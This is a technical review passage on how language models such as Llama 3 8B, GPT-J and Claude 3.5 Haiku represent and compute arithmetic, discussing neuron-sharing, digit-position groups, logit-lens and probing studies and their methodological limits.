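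Goodfire's *a geometric calculator*, a summary by the company behind much of this research, describes the mechanism as a "general-purpose addition module". The evidence so far covers four tasks in one model. Levy and Geva found circles for decimal digits in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the models that Engels and colleagues tested. Those models could therefore use the same method, but the circles alone do not show that they do. Feucht and colleagues asked only about counting forward, not questions such as "What month is four months before July?" or "How many months are there between July and September?"

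The largest gap is the step from 14 to February, which they left for later work. The model might subtract 12, look up each sum separately or convert the sum into an angle on the circle of months. In the last case, the model would use the circle, but only after the addition. Llama's accuracy gives a reason to doubt that this step works equally well however many times the sum goes around the circle. Accuracy falls from 100% for sums up to 12 to 68% for sums from 13 to 24 and 31% for larger ones, although 2, 14 and 26 all correspond to February.

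## From a circuit for one prompt to the whole space of number representations

Llama 3.1 8B uses the same 28 neurons for addition in four different tasks, so a circuit found on one kind of problem can matter for others. But researchers usually look for a circuit by fixing a prompt format, keeping only the problems the model solves, and ranking components by their effect on those problems. Each choice could make the model's mechanism look neater than it is. Several groups have since varied the format, the digit position and the model, and one has run the same tests on more than a hundred quantities.

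### Symbols, code and word problems

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave Llama 3 8B and two smaller relatives the same problems in three formats: symbolic expressions, Python code and word problems. Accuracy varied widely with the format. The smallest model, with about a billion parameters, solved 21% of multiplications written as symbols, 48% as word problems and 73% as code.

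They asked whether such gaps arise because the model uses different neurons for each format. For each operation and format, they took 100 problems the model solves and ranked the MLP neurons at the last token by how much patching each one changes the answer. In Llama 3 8B, they searched from layer 16 onward and kept the top 200 neurons per layer.

For addition, 784 neurons appeared in all three lists. If each list contains 3,200 neurons (200 in each of 16 layers), that is about a quarter of each list. Three unrelated lists of this size would share less than one neuron on average. The shared neurons made up the largest fraction of all listed neurons when the researchers kept only the top 50 to 100 per layer, so the most influential neurons are also the most likely to be shared.

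To test necessity, Naganna and colleagues set the shared neurons to their average activity. Faithfulness fell quickly, but ablating the same number of random neurons had little effect. To test sufficiency, they kept the shared neurons and ablated all the other late MLP neurons. For addition and subtraction, faithfulness came close to the full model's when they kept roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer. For multiplication and division, it rose more slowly as they kept more neurons. They left every attention head and the first half of the network intact, so these neurons are sufficient only for the last stage of the task. Faithfulness here is the ratio of logits that Nikankin and colleagues used, which doesn't measure how often the model answers correctly.

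The researchers then took problems that the model solves in one format but fails in another, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of failed multiplications. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from separate circuits.

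The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. Late neurons in a successful run already favour the right answer, so copying them into a run that went wrong earlier may only supply the finished answer. The result is good evidence that the late layers express answers the same way in all three formats, but weaker evidence that the earlier steps are the same. Some evidence suggests they differ. Naganna and colleagues note that the sparse attention routes Mamidanna and colleagues found for direct arithmetic fail on word problems and code.

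The shared neurons also don't always follow the same rule. A neuron labelled "sum between 150 and 180" in one format may need a different description in another. Using labels devised by Nikankin and colleagues, 54% of neurons had the same kinds of label in all three formats for addition, and 20% to 25% did for the other operations. This is more agreement than chance would produce, since shuffling the labels gave 5% or less.

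### Separate neurons for units, tens and hundreds

Baeumel and colleagues sorted neurons by digit position. In 347 + 231, the units digits are 7 and 1. If a neuron has about the same activity on every problem with 7 and 1 in the units place, and a different activity when those digits change, it probably has something to do with the units. They measured this with the Fisher score:

$$F = \frac{\sum_c n_c(\mu_c-\mu)^2}{\sum_c n_c\,\sigma_c^2}$$

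Here *c* runs over the pairs of digits at one position, *n*_c is the number of problems with that pair, *μ*_c and *σ*_c² are the mean and variance of the neuron's activity on those problems, and *μ* is its mean activity over all problems. A score of 0.6 means the digit pair accounts for 37.5% of the variance in the neuron's activity. With 1,000 problems, a neuron unrelated to the digit pair would score about 0.06.

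They then swapped the activity of one group of neurons between problems. Moving the activity of the units group from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578 should change the answer to 573. The table shows how often the top answer changed to exactly the intended number, using the best of seven thresholds for membership in each group.

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
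| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

These tests are demanding because a random disturbance would rarely change one digit to a chosen value and leave the other two alone. But the separation is imperfect. When the researchers swapped the units group in Llama 3 8B, the probability of the original answer fell by 79 percentage points and the probability of the intended answer rose by 31. The other six combinations of digits from the two answers gained 18 points, and the remaining 30 went to other outputs, such as numbers with a digit from neither answer.

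The groups also make up about 60% of the MLP neurons in the relevant layers of Llama 3 8B, whereas Nikankin and colleagues got high faithfulness in the same model with 1.5%. The two methods select neurons by different criteria, and a neuron can vary reliably with the units digits but have almost no effect on the answer.

How separate the operations look also depends on the method used to select neurons. In Llama 3 8B, the 100 neurons with the highest Fisher scores for addition and the 100 for subtraction overlap by only 9% to 20%, depending on the digit. When neurons are selected by their effect on the answer, also in this model, the sets for two operations share about 70% of their members, by the estimate above.

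All of these problems avoid carrying, which rules out 36 + 59. In a separate experiment, Baeumel and colleagues moved the units group from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, into 347 + 231 = 578. An answer of 572 would mean only the last digit had moved, and 582 would mean the carry had moved too. In such cases, the probability of the answer without the carry rose much more than that of the answer with it. The units group therefore seems to hold the last digit but not the carry.

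If models combine a last digit with a rough size, this result also limits what that size estimate could be. An estimate that stayed near 578 would favour 582, the closest number ending in 2, but the swap favours 572. The estimate would have to work more like a range from 570 to 579, which is hard to distinguish from a tens digit.

Based on a small survey of individual neurons, Baeumel and colleagues suggest that heuristic neurons may be parts of the digit circuits. For example, one neuron that responds to even results belongs to the units group, and one that responds to results from 900 to 999 belongs to the hundreds group. This would make the "bag" of heuristics look more orderly, but they examined only the 20 highest-scoring neurons per group and layer and describe the finding as preliminary.

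The arrangement depends on how a model writes numbers. Gemma 2 9B writes one digit at a time, so at "=" it needs to produce only the hundreds digit. The researchers found a very large hundreds group at that position, a tens group that shrinks sharply after a few layers, and no units group. They suspect the short-lived tens group checks for a carry. A circuit diagram drawn for Llama would therefore be wrong for Gemma, even on the same sum.

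### A model that adds and a model that cannot

Most interpretability studies of arithmetic choose models that are good at it, so it is unclear whether the division of labour they find is related to skill. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* compares GPT-NeoX-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model, with GPT-2 XL. GPT-NeoX-20B solved 97% of small additions and 79% of larger ones, while GPT-2 XL solved 8% of the small additions and none of the larger ones.

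The paper uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream in the middle of the network to see which token the model would predict if it stopped there. In GPT-NeoX-20B, numbers dominate the predictions after the attention steps in layers 9, 12, 14 and 21. Each operand is the top prediction after some attention step in about half of the larger additions, but neither ever becomes a leading prediction after an MLP. The correct sum emerges around layers 35 to 40 of 44, or from layer 26 for small sums. This agrees with the patching results for GPT-J.

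In GPT-2 XL, the predictions after attention and after MLPs look alike, and operands appear after both. The paper suggests that GPT-2 XL lacks the division of labour between the two, and that this hinders the model. Comparing the two models can't establish this, because they also differ in size and training data. A better comparison would keep the architecture fixed by applying the logit lens to GPT-2 XL before and after Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned it to add.

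The logit lens also misses anything a model stores in a form unlike its output. In 64% of cases it showed one operand but not the other, though a model needs both to add. The paper infers that GPT-NeoX-20B holds the other operand implicitly and transforms it step by step, as a function transforms its argument. A simpler explanation is that both operands are present, but only one is in a form the lens can read.

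### One hundred and eight quantities

Kumar and colleagues began with a list of quantities and looked for them in the network, whereas the experiments so far began with a part of the network and tested what it does. The list had 51 quantities for two-digit addition, including the operands, their digits, carries, column sums, the larger operand, and whether the answer is even. It had another 57 for multiplication. They looked for all 108 at the "=" token in five layers each of GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which gives 1,620 cases. They repeated the analysis after removing the output direction of the answer token and after rescaling every activation to the same length.

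Each case could receive four separate verdicts.

| Verdict | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | average activations for different values differ more than with shuffled labels | 89% of 1,620 cases |
| Shaped | a named shape, such as a circle, fits better than a smooth curve | a ribbon or a torus in all 338 clearest cases |
| Owned | the case for the shape gets stronger after removal of related quantities | 19% of 1,330 cases |
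| Causally used | ablating the shape's directions changes the right answer's logit by at least 0.5 more than ablating random ones | about 42% of 1,330 cases |

A quantity needs only one direction that separates the averages to count as "decodable", regardless of how accurately a probe predicts new problems. The test for overlap between quantities is similarly loose. The 78% to 91% of pairs that were closer than chance include any two quantities whose subspaces nearly share a single direction. Half of the subspaces have nine or more dimensions, so two of them can count as overlapping and still differ in most of their dimensions.

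Kumar and colleagues compared candidate shapes by calculating how probable the activations are under each one, averaged over all the ways of placing that shape in the space. This average, called the evidence, penalizes shapes that could fit almost anything. The ribbon, a helix whose radius changes with the number, had the most evidence in 1,208 of 1,457 cases, the torus, which combines circles with two periods, in 230, and the plain helix in 2. The plain helix has only one period, so the comparison did not test Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix, which has four. It does show that one circle and a line are not enough, which Kantamneni and Tegmark also believed.

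To test whether the models use these representations, they ablated the whole subspace found by the probe and, separately, only the directions that the fitted shape occupies (at most five). Accuracy fell by an average of 12.6 percentage points in the first case and 7.7 in the second, so ablating the shape's directions alone produced 61% of the effect. This share ranged from 70% for addition in GPT-J to 32% for addition in Llama, where most of the loss therefore came from parts of the probe's subspace outside the fitted shape.

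### Why the last digit of 23 × 17 is "inherited"

The ownership test addresses a problem with probes, which is that related quantities can produce each other's patterns. For each of 46 quantities, Kumar and colleagues listed in advance the others from which written arithmetic would compute it, plus some close relatives. They removed the subspaces of those related quantities from the activations and fitted the shape again. If *g* is the shape's advantage in log evidence over a smooth curve before the removal, and *g*⊥ its advantage afterwards, they calculate

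$$\Delta = g - g^{\perp}$$

When Δ is negative, the shape has become clearer and the quantity "owns" it. Otherwise the quantity has "inherited" the shape.

Take 23 × 17 = 391. The last digit is 1 because 3 × 7 = 21. Any product that ends in 1 has units digits that multiply to 1, 21 or 81. The average activation for "ends in 1" is therefore a weighted average of the activations for those three:

$$\mu_{\text{ends in 1}} = \frac{n_1\mu_1 + n_{21}\mu_{21} + n_{81}\mu_{81}}{n_1+n_{21}+n_{81}}$$

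The same is true of the other nine digits. Removing every direction that separates 1, 21, 81 and the other products of units digits therefore also removes every direction that separates the last digits. No shape can survive this, so the verdict has to be "inherited", as it was in all 30 cases.

This follows from how averages work, whatever the network does. Even if a model had neurons devoted to the last digit, and its answer depended on them, the last digit's shape would still count as inherited under the test. By the study's own measure, the answer does depend on that shape in GPT-J and Pythia. Kumar and colleagues say they expect the shape to be classified as inherited here. "Inherited" therefore doesn't mean that the model fails to compute the quantity.

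The verdict is more useful when the two operands are stored separately and the probe itself adds them. Removing the operands' subspaces then destroys the line on which the sum seemed to lie, so the sum inherits its shape from the operands. The study reached a verdict on the sum in only ten cases, and in three of them the sum had its own shape.

Even when the averages don't force the result, the rule readily counts a shape as inherited. It does so for a shape whose advantage falls from 30,000 to 25,000 units of log evidence, although a lead of 5 is normally enough to select a shape. The 81% figure therefore includes shapes that would largely survive the removal, so it is an upper estimate of how often a pattern really belongs to another quantity on the list.

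"Owned" has the opposite weakness, since it depends on which related quantities the list leaves out. The study's most detailed example is the sum of the two tens digits in GPT-J's layer 20, which is 3 + 5 = 8 for 36 + 59. Removing the subspaces of both tens digits made the sum's ribbon much clearer, and ablating the ribbon's directions lowered accuracy by 35.5 percentage points. Kumar and colleagues read this as a code for the column sum. But the list omits the full answer, which GPT-J represents at this position by layer 20. If the tens digits sum to 8, the answer lies between 80 and 98, so a representation of the answer alone would also separate the column sums. After the removal, the values from 0 to 18 wind around about twice, as they would if the answer were represented on a circle with period 100.

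### What the small number of full passes means

Of the 1,330 cases, 46 passed all four tests. This result is less severe for probing than it sounds, because tests that each exclude many cases will together exclude nearly all of them. 32% of the cases met the strictest standard for a shape, 19% were owned and about 42% were causally used. If these verdicts were independent, about 33 cases would pass all of them. The actual count is slightly higher, so the small total isn't a sign that the properties exclude each other.

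The 46 cases include only 26 distinct combinations of model, task, layer and quantity, because the study counts each preparation of the activations separately. Five combinations passed under all three preparations. The thresholds also affect which cases pass. Raising the causal threshold from 0.5 to 1.0 logits cuts the share of causally used cases among the main quantities from 46% to 20%.

The kinds of quantity that own their shapes are more informative than the total.

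| Kind of quantity | Cases | Owned | Passed all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger or smaller operand, difference | 252 | 108 | 10 |
| Column sums with the incoming carry | 180 | 49 | 7 |
| Digits of the operands | 298 | 33 | 2 |
| Column sums without it | 151 | 30 | 7 |
| Operands | 124 | 25 | 17 |
| Products of single digits | 98 | 5 | 3 |
| Sum | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Digits of the answer | 129 | 0 | 0 |
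| Carries | 88 | 0 | 0 |

Owned shapes are most common for quantities that column addition never needs, such as the larger operand, and the carry never has one. The averages again explain much of the result for carries. When two numbers are added, for example, the carry from the units depends only on the sum of the units digits, which is on the carry's list. Whether a shape is owned is therefore a poor guide to the steps of a calculation. It is also a poor guide to what the model uses, since owned and inherited shapes were causally used about equally often.

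Reading only at "=" narrows the study further, because a quantity could be represented separately at the operand tokens but already be mixed with others at "=". In Llama, ablating the main addition quantities at this position had no effect in layers 4 and 8 but lowered accuracy by 28 percentage points in layer 16, which is about where Baeumel and colleagues found attention bringing in the operands in Llama 3 8B. Averages over all five layers therefore mix those where the model is computing the sum with those where these quantities don't affect the answer.

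The study is a recent preprint, and its code is due to be released only with the final version, so other groups have had little chance to check it. Its best-supported finding is that the four verdicts often differ for the same activations.

### Many features along one curve

If quantities overlap so much, the separate features in a circuit may be pieces of something continuous. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) describe such a case in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines of text, which requires tracking how many characters the current line already contains. They found features that each respond to a range of counts, with neighbouring ranges overlapping. Together these features cover a single curve, along which the count increases. According to Kumar and colleagues' summary, the model twists this curve to estimate the distance to the end of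 the line.

Someone who traced one prompt would see a few active features and might describe them as detectors for values such as "about 40 characters". At another point in the line, they would see different features and might draw a different circuit. Both descriptions would be correct, but they would leave out that the features are neighbours on one curve, which the model transforms as a whole.

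An invented example with last digits shows how this can make an ablation misleading. Suppose ten features, one for each digit, sit 36° apart on a circle. Each feature's activation is 1 for its own digit, 0.81 for the digits next to it, 0.31 for the digits two steps away, and 0 for the rest. For a sum ending in 5, five features are active, and their contributions add up to an arrow of length 2.5 pointing exactly at 5.

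Now we remove the feature for 5. For sums ending in 5, the arrow shrinks to 1.5 but still points at 5, because the features on either side balance each other. For sums ending in 6, the arrow turns 14° towards 7, and for sums ending in 4 it turns 14° towards 3. If the later layers respond mainly to the angle, removing the "ends in 5" feature harms the model's answers to sums ending in 4 and 6 more than its answers to sums ending in 5. A researcher who tested only sums ending in 5 could conclude that the feature hardly matters.

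Llama's 28 neurons also produce the correct angle for a sum only when combined. But whether a representation is continuous needs to be tested in each case, since Llama's circle of weekdays behaved more like seven separate states than a ring.

### Correct but local, or parts of our own choosing

The gap between the circuits and the crowded space that Kumar and colleagues found has two possible explanations. The first is that the circuits are correct but local. On this view, a model has distinct parts, each study finds the ones that matter for its prompts, and the overlap appears because a probe combines everything that varies with the same digits. Studying more prompts would then reveal more parts without changing the description of those already found.

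The other possibility is that the space has no such parts. Researchers rank components, set a threshold and name the ones that pass it, and they could have drawn the boundaries elsewhere. Heuristic neurons, digit groups and arcs of a circle would then be different ways of dividing the same activity, and testing more prompts would keep changing the divisions.

The evidence for how numbers move through the model differs from the evidence for how they are combined. Experiments with patching, restricted attention and the logit lens, in models from several families, support the view that attention carries the operands to the last token, where MLPs produce the answer. Token positions and attention heads are also physical parts of the network, so researchers don't have to invent their boundaries. This part of the account looks correct for direct sums such as 36 + 59, but word problems and code need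 additional routes.

Inside the MLPs, the boundaries depend much more on the method. For the same model, one selection rule picks out 1.5% of the neurons and another picks out 60%, and the two lead to different conclusions about whether addition and subtraction share most of their neurons. The labels of shared neurons often change with the format. A list of the features active on a single prompt is an even poorer map of the model's number representations, and in an attribution graph it also includes error nodes.

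Yet the interventions succeed far more often than chance would predict. Swapping a group of neurons associated with the units digit often changes only that digit, and replacing Claude's feature for 6 and 9 changed a publication year as predicted. These results would be hard to explain if the divisions were arbitrary. They support the claim that the model keeps the last digit partly separate from the rest of the number, but they don't show that it does so through a particular set of neurons.

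Ablating a feature could help decide between the two views of it. If "ends in 5" is a separate part, removing it should damage only sums ending in 5. If it is one stretch of a circle, the damage should spread to sums ending in 4 and 6, with errors shifting in opposite directions on the two sides. Nikankin and colleagues found that ablating a heuristic usually harmed problems that fit it more than problems that did not, which favours separate parts. But they drew their comparison problems from everything outside the rule, so averaging could have hidden damage to the nearest neighbours.
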